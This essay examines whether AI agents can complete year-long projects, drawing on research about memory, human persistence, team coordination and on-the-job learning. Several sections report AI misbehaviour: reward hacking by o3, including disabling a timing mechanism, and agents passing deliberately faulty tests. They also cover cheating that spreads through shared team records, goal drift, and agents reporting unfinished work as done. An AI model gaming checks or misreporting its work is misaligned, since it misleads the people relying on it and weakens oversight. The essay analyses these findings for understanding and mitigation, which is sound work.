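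Agents can also fail when they have the right information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In 71 of them, the error began in the agents' picture of the task, which includes their goals, plans, evidence and memories. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A Claude model did the tracing, and most of the runs were short attempts to answer research questions, so the percentages may not apply to a year of programming. But better storage would not have helped an agent that ignored what it had just read. Jin and colleagues' bug-fixing results are consistent with this, since agents that kept their whole conversation did hardly better than those that started afresh.

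### Memory per step

In the token table, long projects appear to need ever more memory. If an agent kept its whole history in its context window, a project ten times as long would need a window ten times as large by the end. The project would also take about ten times as many steps, so the model would process roughly a hundred times as much text in total.

Some forecasters reply that long projects don't inherently require memory at each step to grow with the project's length, because people complete them without it. A programmer in the ninth year of a ten-year project has the same brain as in the first year and still thinks about only a few things at a time. If current models do need more memory at each step as projects get longer, developers can look for a design that doesn't.

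The argument is sound but incomplete, and it has support from theory. Belcak and colleagues point out that the usual definition of computation assumes a worker who takes in a limited amount at a time and has a finite number of states of mind. But that worker also has an unlimited supply of paper. A ten-year project leaves more decisions, documents and old reasons in people's long-term memories and files than a one-year project does. Each step may need only a little of this information, but finding the relevant part may get harder as the total grows.

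The human example also doesn't show when AI will manage the same thing. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that a thinking machine can use that little power, but nobody uses this to forecast when data centers will. The forecasters who make the argument expect AI companies to solve the problem as part of their ordinary progress, but that is a prediction about research and needs its own evidence.

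The evidence so far is favorable for short tasks. Belcak and colleagues' agents did almost as well as usual when a scaffold made them keep their state on a short page and update it after every action. Without a scaffold, a model may not find a compact method while reading, even when one exists. Yen and colleagues' cup task needs only a fixed amount of memory, but models still did worse as the list of swaps grew.

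METR's trend offers only limited reassurance about agents' memory. Google first offered a million-token context window in 2024, and the leading windows are about the same size now, while horizons have gone from minutes to 27 hours. Larger leading windows therefore can't explain the growth in horizons. But 27 hours of work is only about 135,000 tokens at the human rate, which fits easily into one window. If memory does limit agents, the effect may not be clear until they attempt tasks that take people longer than a month, and METR hasn't measured any such tasks.

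## Motivation and persistence

A programmer with a perfect memory might still never finish a billing system, because by the fourth month the interesting design decisions are over and the remaining work is moving customers across one batch at a time. If people fail at long projects mostly because they stop wanting to do them, human failure rates are a poor guide to what an equally skilled AI agent could do, since the agent doesn't get bored. The AI Futures Project attributes the short horizon of METR's baseliners to people's unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay.

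A simple model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a person's failure hazard is constant and has two parts, one from quitting and one from mistakes, and let q be the share that comes from quitting. A worker who makes the same mistakes but never quits has a horizon of

h / (1 − q),

where h is the person's horizon. If quitting accounts for half of the hazard, the horizon doubles, and if it accounts for 90%, the horizon becomes ten times as long. For the baseliners' 1.5 hours to become the eight hours METR had expected, q would have to be 81%. To match the 27 hours of today's public models, it would have to be 94%.

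These figures are rough because people don't fail at a constant hazard rate. But the formula separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that lack of will could make human horizons look many times shorter than human skill would allow, and that a tireless worker could still have a finite horizon because they would still make mistakes.

### Who finishes

The psychologist Angela Duckworth defines grit as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. She measures it with a questionnaire that asks people how well statements such as "Setbacks don't discourage me" describe them. In *Cognitive and Noncognitive Predictors of Success* (2019), she and her colleagues analyzed data on 11,258 cadets who entered West Point, the US Army's academy, over a decade.

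Different traits predicted which West Point cadets finished and which got good grades. According to Penn Almanac's *Predicting Success*, grit was crucial to getting through the six weeks of training before classes begin, while cognitive ability was the best predictor of grades. Grit and physical ability mattered more than cognitive ability for graduating within four years. However, West Point selects cadets partly by exam scores, so they differ less in cognitive ability than most people do, and it would probably matter more to finishing in a less selective group.

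Grit matters much less for the quality of the work. *Mindset about Talent Moderates the Effect of Grit on Academic Performance* (Wetzler, Farina and colleagues, 2024) studied one class of cadets. A difference of one standard deviation in entrance exam scores was associated with a difference of 0.63 standard deviations in first-semester grades, compared with 0.11 for grit.

Even the effect on finishing is smaller than early reports suggested. In 2009 Duckworth and Patrick Quinn wrote that cadets with grit one standard deviation above average were 99% more likely to complete the summer training. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2016) point out in *Much Ado about Grit* that this is impossible, because about 94% of all cadets completed it. The 99% was an increase in the odds (the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing). A rise in the completion rate from 95% to 97.5% roughly doubles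 the odds.

That is a small gain over one summer, but it halves the number of dropouts, which matters more when the work lasts longer. Suppose a project consists of ten stretches, each as discouraging as that summer. Someone with a 95% chance of getting through each stretch has a 60% chance of finishing all ten. At 97.5% per stretch, the chance of finishing is 78%. This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, since people who have gotten through several stretches are less likely to quit in the next.

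Credé and colleagues combined 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. They found only a moderate correlation between grit and either performance or staying in a program, and a very strong one between grit and conscientiousness, a trait psychologists had been measuring for decades. Conscientiousness correlates with academic performance at a little over 0.2, and cognitive ability at about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the more conscientious half has a 57% chance of getting above-average grades, while a student in the more able half has a 67% chance. Outside education, *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* reports that grit's links to income and job prestige in a German sample were about a third as strong as those of cognitive ability.

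Will may still be important despite these results, because questionnaires measure it badly and a trait that almost everyone in a group has enough of can't explain who drops out. Dropout rates can be more informative. *The grit effect* reports that about half of the candidates in a 24-day selection course for US Army special forces withdraw voluntarily, although all of them qualified through a 30-day preparation course. Some presumably leave because they expect to fail, so even a voluntary withdrawal may reflect a lack of ability.

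Refusing to quit can also waste years. Credé and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein, who spent years on an approach to general relativity that rested on a mathematical error, and who made progress after consulting better mathematicians. They suggest that grit helps most when a task is hard but well defined, and may do harm when success depends on abandoning a bad strategy. In the billing system example, persistence helps with moving customers across in batches, but persisting with the wrong database could ruin the project.

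### Putting work off

People who intend to finish may still delay until it is too late. Steel (2007), in *The nature of procrastination*, reviewed 691 correlations and found that people procrastinate more when a task is unpleasant, when its reward is far off and when they doubt they can do it. Impulsive people also procrastinate more. Steel combined these findings in a formula:

motivation = (expectancy × value) / (sensitivity to delay × delay)

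Expectancy is how likely the person thinks success is, value is how much they want the result, and impulsive people are more sensitive to delay. If the only reward for replacing the billing system comes at the end of December, the programmer's motivation in the last month is twelve times what it was at the start of January. Until autumn, a task with a reward that same afternoon can easily be more motivating. By this account, a project's length alone makes it harder to keep working on, even if no step is difficult.

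However, procrastination often does limited damage. Steel's review found an average correlation of only about −0.2 between procrastination and academic performance. Students face deadlines that make them start eventually, so procrastination might do more harm in a year of unsupervised work.

The best-known experiment on whether deadlines help is no longer reliable evidence. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2001) describes a study in which 60 people had about three weeks to proofread three texts, each containing 100 deliberate errors. Participants earned 10 cents per error found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Those with evenly spaced deadlines reportedly found 136 of the 300 errors on average, those who set their own deadlines found 104, and those with a single final deadline found 70.

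*Psychological Science* retracted the 2002 study on September 2, 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*). The journal could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete, and both authors agreed to the retraction. Two days earlier, in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had presented what they considered evidence of fraud in the data. Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies and said that the surviving records were not enough to answer the questions about them.

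A failed replication had prompted the scrutiny. In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2024), Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin repeated the proofreading experiment with 120 people and twice the pay. Deadlines made no detectable difference to errors found, lateness or earnings. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) also found, in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination on a lengthy task nor helped more people complete it.

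In the original study, all 60 participants handed in all three texts, but in Hyndman and Bisin's replication only 54 of 120 did, and 51 never submitted even the first. Of those 51, 19 never logged in after the opening session, and another 19 completed at least a page before giving up. Ability probably wasn't the obstacle, since the participants were fluent English speakers and those who finished reported spending about three and a half hours on all three texts. Those who didn't finish could have collected another $5 by submitting blank answers, which would have taken about 30 clicks.

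So fewer than half of a group of capable adults completed a few hours of tedious work. On a task like this q must be close to 100%, which supports the AI Futures Project's explanation of METR's human figure. The result is weaker evidence about the programmer, who would lose a salary and a reputation by quitting. As the stakes rise, an agent could avoid a smaller share of failures just by being tireless.

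### Agents that stop early

AI agents don't get tired, but they sometimes stop before the work is done. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs and found that GPT-4 had abandoned the task prematurely in 8 of 31, and the later model o1 in 16 of 32. The rise doesn't mean that o1 gave up more readily. It was failing at harder tasks and had largely stopped repeating failed actions, so other causes made up a larger share of its remaining failures.

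A model may give up on a task because it misjudges how much room is left in its context window. The software company Cognition described a case in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), an account of adapting its coding agent to a new Anthropic model. The model tracked its remaining room but underestimated it, and it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it thought it was running out. The problem went away when Cognition gave it a window of a million tokens but let it use only 200,000. People who are short of time may also cut corners, but a manager can rarely fix that with a single change.

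Both examples involve old models. Agents now complete half of 27-hour tasks, at least when a program checks the result, so they can't be abandoning most of those tasks in the first hour or two. Developers can also build a scaffold that keeps an agent running until its tests pass, so if early stopping were the agents' only problem with persistence, a few lines of code might fix it.

Persistence helps only if more time leads to more progress. The AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that when METR gave people a hard task, they usually did better the longer they spent on it, while AI agents' scores levelled off. Continuing for another month doesn't help an agent that has run out of useful ideas. An agent may also stop early because it misjudges its work. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents are poor at judging finished code, so one that declares unfinished work done may have failed to detect that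 anything is missing.

### Passing the test instead of doing the task

Making agents continue until the tests pass is also risky, because there may be an easier way to pass a test than doing the work. METR described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the timing mechanism.

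METR found cheating of this kind in about 30% of o3's runs on the eight-hour research tasks, but in under 1% of its runs on HCAST. Agents could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether it had done what the user intended, it answered no all ten times, so the cheating was not a simple misunderstanding.

In another experiment, *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In one version, GPT-5 passed the altered tests 76% of the time. An honest programmer would tell someone that the tests were wrong.

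People also meet targets in ways that defeat their purpose. The American bank Wells Fargo estimated in 2017 that employees under pressure to meet sales targets might have opened up to 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. But most of the participants who dropped out of the proofreading experiment didn't even submit blank answers to collect $5. Hyndman and Bisin suggest that these participants may have meant to come back later, or may have felt it was wrong to accept money for work they hadn't done.

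### Keeping the same goal for months

The programmer wants the new billing system to work partly for personal reasons. They will have to maintain it, and angry customers will call them. This stake helps them remember the project's purpose even when nobody mentions it for weeks. An agent gets its goal from its instructions, which become a small part of the text it has to process as that text grows.

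*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents hold on to such a goal. Each agent received an explicit goal at the start, then faced pressure from its environment to pursue a competing one. All the models drifted to some degree. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. At 40,000 tokens a day, that is about two and a half days of human reading and thinking. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors.

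These models are far behind today's, and a scaffold can partly fix the problem by repeating the original instructions at every step. This would annoy a human employee, but it uses only a few of an agent's tokens. A person's ability to remember a goal without reminders is therefore not much of an advantage if the goal fits on a page. It matters more when the written goal leaves something out. For example, the instruction "Move all customers to the new system by December" omits an exception for customers who are disputing an invoice and should stay on the old system for now. A programmer who cares whether customers get the right bills may notice this without being told, whereas an agent could follow the instruction exactly and cause problems.

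Constancy may matter less to human success than effort does. Half of the grit questionnaire covers whether people keep the same interests, and Credé and colleagues found that this half predicted success less well than the half about effort. But it measures changes of interest over years, and someone who takes up a new hobby every year may still finish a work project.

The earlier formula can include the agent's own weaknesses. Let g be the hazard that comes from stopping early, gaming tests and drifting from the goal, as a fraction of the person's total hazard. An agent that otherwise makes the same mistakes as the person then has a horizon of

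h / (1 − q + g).

If quitting causes half of the person's failures, an agent with no such weaknesses has twice the person's horizon. If g is a quarter, the agent's horizon is only a third longer, and if g is a half, the two horizons are equal. Agents probably have the advantage on dull work with a reliable test, where q is large and developers can keep g small. The comparison is less favorable to them on a project like the billing system, because the programmer has good reasons to stay and much of the goal is hard to test.

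A false report of success can also do more harm than a resignation, because the manager may take longer to discover it. When a programmer resigns in March, the manager knows that day and can hire a replacement. If an agent wrongly reports in March that it has moved all the customers, the manager may not find out until the June invoices go out.

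## Institutional support

Suppose a programmer starts building a billing system in January and resigns in March, and a replacement finishes it in December. The firm has completed a year-long project, but neither programmer has worked on it for a year. Managers who trust a good programmer with a year's work have mostly seen people do such work inside firms, with help from colleagues. Their experience may therefore be much better evidence of how long a firm can keep a project going than of how long a person can.

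Few people work for months without hearing from anyone, and most projects that last for months involve several people. Even Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem mostly in secret, needed a referee to find the gap in his proof and Richard Taylor to help fix it. A ten-year project will also probably lose much of its original staff, since the median American employee had been with the same employer for 3.9 years in January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

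### What an organization supplies

On the billing system, a manager divides the work, sets goals for each month and decides what to drop when time runs short. Colleagues review the code, and the finance department complains when a test invoice is wrong. If the programmer leaves, the firm hires a replacement, who can read the old code, tickets and email. Each of these supports could turn a failed project into a finished one, but researchers have measured some much better than others.

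Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 comparisons of people who received feedback with people who did not. Feedback raised performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker to about the 66th percentile, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons. Many of the tasks were short, so the average may not apply to a year of programming.

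Code review seems to prevent some faults from reaching users. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2014) studied three large open-source projects. It estimated that a component had up to two extra faults after release if few of its changes were reviewed, and up to five extra if reviewers took little part in discussing those changes. Teams that review carefully may also be more careful in other ways, so review may not account for the whole difference.

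Replacing a person is harder than filling a position on a firm's organization chart. In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues looked at 1,932 popular projects and found that 16% had at some point lost all their core developers. Only 41% of those survived, and they did so because new developers took over. A firm should do better because it can offer a salary, but the new programmer still has to learn the system. METR's contractors were many times slower than insiders on the same tasks, which gives an idea of how slow a new programmer's first weeks can be.

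The evidence for interim goals is weaker, since the best-known experiment on deadlines has been retracted and its replication found no detectable benefit. Good records helped interrupted programmers work twice as fast in DeLine and Parnin's experiment, but it lasted only one laboratory session. No study has removed all of these supports from a year-long project to see how many people would still finish.

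### 160 people for one year

Kokotajlo's thought experiment involves tasks that would take a professional 160 years. Nobody has completed one, so readers may want to substitute something observable, such as what 160 people can do in a year.

Fred Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, explained why this doesn't work for software. Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued that people and months are interchangeable only when the workers don't need to communicate, as in reaping wheat. If everyone on a project must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 160 people form 12,720. If each pair talked for ten minutes a week, each of the 160 people would spend 26.5 hours a week talking to the others.

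Firms avoid most of this by dividing people into teams. With 16 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talking across teams, the number of pairs falls to 840. An ordinary member would spend an hour and a half a week on coordination, and a leader four hours. But this works only if the teams' tasks are separate enough for most people to ignore what the other teams are doing.

Newcomers also take up the time of people who already know the work. In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but they take two months to finish the work planned for the first. Nine person-months remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, leaving the other two to do the work. The five people then have seven person-months left, so the project takes at least 4.4 months in total, compared with five if the manager had added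 nobody. Brooks expected the extra work of redividing the task and testing the result to use up this small gain. Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," came from such cases.

A columnist in Communications of the ACM (2019) calls Brooks's law mostly a description of bad management and prefers a finding from Steve McConnell's survey of cost studies, that extra people can shorten a software project's most efficient schedule by at most about 25%. That is more encouraging than Brooks's law, but extra people still cannot replace most of the years a project needs. If a project would most efficiently take 40 people four years, no number of people could finish it in less than about three.

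The exchange also conflicts with how METR measures task length. METR doesn't count a larger quantity of independent work as a longer task, so work that 160 people could do in a year without consulting each other is a one-year task. If the work can't be divided like that, 160 people will need more than a year. Large organizations therefore aren't evidence of how well anyone would do at a 160-year task, but they do show that a firm can complete an enormous project even though none of its workers has an enormous horizon. The same could be true of a firm that uses AI agents.

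### With a manager's feedback or without it

Steve Newman points out in *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* (2025) that an agent doing METR's tasks never has to deal with other people or agents. METR rated its longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", meaning features of real work that tidy tests leave out. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

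This matters little for a task of a few hours, because programmers often work for an afternoon without talking to anyone, but it matters much more for a task of several years. In a January 2026 note, METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's job with no feedback at all. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks includes a back-and-forth with a person.

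The billing system shows how much the two readings would differ. Under the first, the agent starts in January with a two-page description and asks the finance department which old discounts still apply. In March a reviewer notices that the new system rounds every line of an invoice instead of the total. In June the first fifty customers move to the new system, and two complain. In September the manager drops a feature that nobody wants any more. If the manager spends an hour a week on the project and reviewers spend two, people contribute 150 hours to a 2,000-hour project over 50 weeks. The agent has to ask sensible questions and use the answers well, but it doesn't have to foresee everything.

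Under the second reading, the agent gets the same two pages and nobody looks at its work until December. It has to guess which discounts apply, find the rounding error itself and anticipate what customers will complain about. Some of the missing information may be known only to people in the finance department, in which case no amount of skill would be enough. Firms hardly ever ask programmers to work like this, so nobody knows how often people would succeed. An agent that succeeded half the time might be better than any human programmer. Even an agent that always failed might be a good replacement for the firm's current programmer, since the job would rarely require working this way.

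Some invented figures show how much the choice could change a horizon. Suppose that in 5% of weeks the programmer makes a mistake that will ruin the project unless someone catches it in time, and that the programmer alone catches 60% of these mistakes. That leaves a 2% chance of ruin each week, so 36% of projects survive 50 weeks. If colleagues catch nine out of ten of the remaining mistakes, the weekly chance falls to 0.2% and 90% of projects survive. The programmer's 50% horizon rises from about 34 weeks to about seven working years, with no change in skill. In general, if others catch a share c of the mistakes that a worker misses, and the hazard is small and constant, the worker's horizon is about

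h / (1 − c),

where h is the horizon without help.

People's apparently unlimited horizons may therefore be due in large part to c. Newman argues in a footnote about human reliability that a fair comparison for an AI is a person plus the co-workers they could ask for help. METR's baseliners had no such help, so their results can't show how large c is for people.

### Teams of agents

An AI agent can have most of the same institutional support as a human employee. A person can review its work every week, or other agents can act as managers, reviewers and replacements. A new agent can be started in seconds and can read the project's records much faster than a new employee can. If agents coordinated as well as people do in a good firm, a short horizon might not prevent an agent from contributing to long projects.

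Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, organized AI agents like a human software team. A manager agent worked out which parts of the program depended on which others and assigned the parts to two or four engineer agents. Each engineer worked on its own copy of the code and had to test a change before the manager merged it. With all three models tested, the team did better than a lone agent at both writing software libraries and reproducing research papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about six percentage points on each task. The model that was weakest at reproducing papers gained almost 26 points on that task.

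With the Claude model, the teams cost two to four times as much as the lone agent, so some of the gain might have come from doing more work. But giving the lone agent twice as many steps hardly helped and sometimes made its results worse, so at least some of the gain apparently came from dividing and checking the work.

Two agents can also do worse than one. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which each agent added a feature to the same program. The features were compatible but affected overlapping code. The agents could message each other but had no manager or shared plan. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

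Later models have worked in much larger groups. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to recreate large existing programs without internet access. The agents had no manager, so they claimed parts of the work, reviewed each other's code and merged it themselves. In groups of 128, some agents began choosing reviewers for their experience. In one group of 32, peers approved a change, withdrew approval when another agent found a case where the change failed, and approved it again after its author fixed it.

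| Study and task | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, reproducing papers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 57.2% | 63.3% with a manager and two engineers |
| Geng and Neubig, writing libraries (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 53.1% | 59.1% with a manager and four engineers |
| Khatua and colleagues, adding two features | about 50% | about 25% with two agents |
| Zhan and colleagues, five large programs | 19.3% | 28.8% with 128 agents |
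| Zhan and colleagues, one of the five (pandoc) | 33.9% | 55.1% with 1,024 agents |

The gains in the largest groups were far from proportional to the number of agents. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, going from 128 agents to 1,024 added only four points. The lone agent had six hours, while the largest group had a total of 6,144 agent-hours. The results show that a group can get further than a lone agent in the same time, but they don't show that a lone agent would have failed with more time.

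*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a stricter comparison by giving teams and single agents the same amount of computing. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning in a game where each step depends on the previous ones. Every type of team did worse than a single agent on the planning task. This suggests that teams would also do poorly on long tasks in METR's sense, because those consist of steps that depend on each other. Having a coordinator check the agents' work did limit the damage from mistakes. Errors were amplified 4.4 times with a coordinator, by the paper's measure, compared with 17.2 times when agents worked independently.

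The overhead Brooks described appears to affect agents too, but it is unclear at what team size it begins to outweigh the benefits of adding more. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between one and 32 agents build web applications. The text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they interpret as the most efficient team size. But the total text processed kept rising with every agent added, and the low figure per agent could simply mean that each one had little to do, so eight agents may not be more efficient than one.

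Agents are also more alike than human colleagues are, which makes their reviews of each other's work less useful. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new code branch the same name. Suppose each of three reviewers catches half of all mistakes. If they miss mistakes independently, together they catch 87.5%, but if they all miss the same ones, they catch only half. Using different models for the reviews might help, as would having a person do some of them.

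In other experiments, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game. All the games were bad, whether or not the agents had a chief executive or assigned roles. The older models repeatedly made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Some newer ones avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files, and only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared code widely and merged most of its changes. Coordination therefore seems to be improving with newer models, as one would expect if developers train for it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would do so instead of continuing to rely on elaborate prompts.

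None of these studies measured a task horizon. No one timed people on the same tasks, and a score of 55% on a program's tests doesn't mean that a team has a 55% chance of finishing the program. The results suggest that well-organized teams often get further on large pieces of software than single agents do, but they don't show that teams can do work two or ten times as long.

### When cheating spreads

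Shared records and reviews are some of the most useful things a firm provides, but they can also spread bad habits among agents. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test that correct code would always fail, along with instructions not to write code just to pass the test and to report the problem if it couldn't be solved as specified.

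When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause, Vaid found, was a single line telling teams that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Among agents that could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

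Catching a cheat was not enough to stop later agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents copied rejected cheats far less often than those marked as accepted, so rejection had some effect. But the record still contained working code that passed an otherwise impossible test, and agents could copy the method however it was labelled.

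In a human team, everyone else can learn from a rejected change. People copy rule-breaking too, as the Wells Fargo scandal suggests, but Vaid tested no people, so the experiments can't show whether agents are more prone to it. The agents also differed greatly. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

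Some ordinary management practices reduced cheating. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterwards. Replacing the agent also helped. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A firm can replace an agent much more easily than a programmer, and could do so after every task if it had good notes. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, although someone would have to write them for the billing system.

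### Comparing an agent with a person in a firm

Institutional support undermines the analogy less than it changes what should be compared. A manager choosing between the programmer and an agent should compare how well each would do with the help available at the firm. If neither could finish the billing system alone, that would not be a reason to prefer the programmer.

The analogy fails if people benefit much more than agents from the same help. Suppose the agent is as good as the programmer when each works alone, with a horizon of 34 weeks, but colleagues catch only half of the mistakes it misses, perhaps because it reports them as successes. With support, its horizon is about 69 weeks, compared with seven years for the programmer, and its chance of finishing a 50-week project is 61%, compared with the programmer's 90%. Measuring their horizons without colleagues would miss this difference.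 In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, telling agents that a request had failed and letting them try once more helped only a little, but nobody gave programmers the same feedback and second attempt.

Help also takes people's time. The programmer in the earlier example needed 150 hours of it, and an agent that needed 1,500 would save the firm little. Longer horizons should reduce how often someone has to step in, but according to METR's note, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. If an agent needs help half as often but each problem takes twice as long, its colleagues spend as much time helping it as before.

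## Learning on the job

Between starting the billing system in January and finishing it in December, the programmer learns which old discounts conflict, which parts of the code break easily and whom to ask in the finance department. If people need this kind of learning to get through long projects, beyond the skill to do a day's work, an AI agent that matched the programmer on the first day could be well behind by spring.

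To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the programmer begins with a 4% chance each week of making a mistake that ruins the project, and that this drops to 0.5% after 12 weeks of learning the system. The programmer then has a 51% chance of getting through 50 weeks without ruining the project. An agent that starts at 4% and never improves has a 13% chance. A trial in the first week would not distinguish them, because each would have a 96% chance of passing.

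Learning can also make people faster without making them more likely to finish. That saves a firm money but has little to do with horizons, because METR doesn't penalize an agent for working slowly. Unfortunately, most research on how people improve at their jobs measures speed.

### Newcomers and insiders

Kwa and colleagues compared METR's maintainers, who know its code well, with skilled contractors who were new to it. Four jobs allow a direct comparison:

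| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that fails because of a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Another small fix, in a slightly different version | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

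A mark of 1 means a maintainer would accept the work as it was, 0.75 means it was acceptable despite quibbles, and 0.25 means it needed minor changes first. So the contractor hadn't quite finished the job with the smallest gap.

Newcomers needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes on all four jobs, including the one that took a maintainer four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know unfamiliar code than the severalfold slowdown on every job that the ratios suggest. Another small comparison by Kwa and colleagues supports this reading. They had contractors fix six faults from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source programs. Each fault came with an estimate of how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code. Four faults rated at under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two rated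 at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimate.

If newcomers mostly lose an hour or two at the start, insiders have only a small advantage on a 27-hour task. But ten jobs are too few to settle this, and newcomers on a longer task may run into unfamiliar code every day.

AI models also attempted METR's internal jobs, and their results fit the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The models knew the tools, which the contractors often didn't, but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. They failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at the comment-writing job, which took a maintainer five minutes. These were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1, so the result is better evidence of the kind of difficulty than of what today's agents can do.

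People keep improving at a job long after the first hour or two. In *Tenure and Output* (2008), Kathryn Shaw and Edward Lazear found that workers who installed car windows produced 53% more after a year than when they were hired. In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus found that the number of tasks new programmers completed each month levelled off within a few months on small and medium projects, but took up to a year on a large one. The tasks were also getting harder, and after adjusting for this, Zhou and Mockus found that productivity was still rising at the end of three years.

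Some of this comes from simple repetition. Theodore Wright found in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936) that the labor needed for each plane fell by about 20% whenever the total number built doubled. The nth plane therefore takes

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−0.32),

where T(1) is the labor for the first. If moving customers to the new billing system followed the same curve, and the first of 50 batches took 40 hours, the last would take about 11. All 50 would take about 800 hours, compared with 2,000 for someone who never got faster. But Wright's curve describes a whole factory, whose tools and organization also improved, and a programmer designs a billing system only once.

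The tasks firms give newcomers are the best sign that learning affects more than speed. Zhou and Mockus found that programmers took about three years to reach the tasks most central to a project. Firms may have been waiting for suitable openings, but they probably also expected newcomers to make worse mistakes on the important parts. A manager who gives a new programmer a year-long project is relying partly on what the programmer will learn during it.

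### Knowledge that documents don't hold

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a reason to expect such mistakes. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a "theory", his term for the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world. Someone who has this theory can explain why each part of the program is the way it is and see how a new requirement fits into the design.

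One of Naur's examples was a compiler written by one group and extended by another. The second group had full documentation and the first group's advice. Even so, several of its proposals ignored features of the design that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The first group saw this at once. Other programmers later maintained the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that nobody can recover a program's theory from its documentation alone.

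An agent whose parameters never change is in the second group's position at the start of every new conversation, even when it wrote the code itself. Deng and colleagues' agents failed similarly, breaking old features as they kept adding new ones. An agent working on the billing system might read in June that the database was chosen in February for speed, but not understand which later changes would make it slow.

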